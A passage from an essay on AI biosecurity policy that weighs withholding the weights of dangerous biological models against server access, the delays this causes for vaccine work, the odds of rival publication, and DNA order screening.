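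Carter and Butchello reply that server access can help more people than a download does, because many scientists lack the computers or technical skill to run a model themselves. That is true, but the server's owner can still raise the price, see what rivals are working on or shut the server down. An independent platform with published criteria and a right of appeal would be better. It could still favour famous universities, so one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a person to help judge applications rather than leaving them to automated checks. The objection to concentrated control is strongest when a company withholds a harmless model for profit. For a handful of level 4 models, such control seems acceptable if it keeps them away from attackers.

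Withholding weights can also slow defensive work. A model that predicts how a new virus will behave could help vaccine developers as well as someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. A two-week wait for user checks would be a nuisance in an ordinary year, but at the start of an epidemic it could lead to deaths. Platforms could largely avoid this delay by approving vaccine laboratories and public health agencies before an emergency. They would still miss some people, since nobody can list in advance everyone who might help.

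The hardest objection to withholding weights is that it may achieve nothing if another developer publishes an equivalent model. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can freely publish, with little testing, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. If ten groups could build a model, and each had an independent 10% chance of publishing it in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 65%. With two groups it would be 19%. Withholding should therefore stay effective longest for models that need rare data or a lot of computing power, and it may be nearly pointless for a small model that dozens of laboratories could train next month.

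A delay can still be useful. According to Özcan and colleagues, Epoch AI found in 2024 that open-weight language models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If biological models showed a similar gap, the first developer could use those months to warn governments and help them prepare before anyone else published.

They could, for example, improve the screening of DNA orders, which works no matter who holds the weights. Many suppliers compare each order with known pathogens and toxins and check who is buying. For a harmless sequence, good practice is to confirm that the customer belongs to a suitable institution. If the sequence resembles a pathogen or toxin, the supplier often asks for proof that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. NTI proposes nothing this strict for access to models. Screening fails if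 the customer finds a supplier that doesn't do it, or if the software doesn't recognise a new design as dangerous. A developer that has withheld its weights can let the software's makers test their product against the model's designs and fix the gaps before an attacker has the model.
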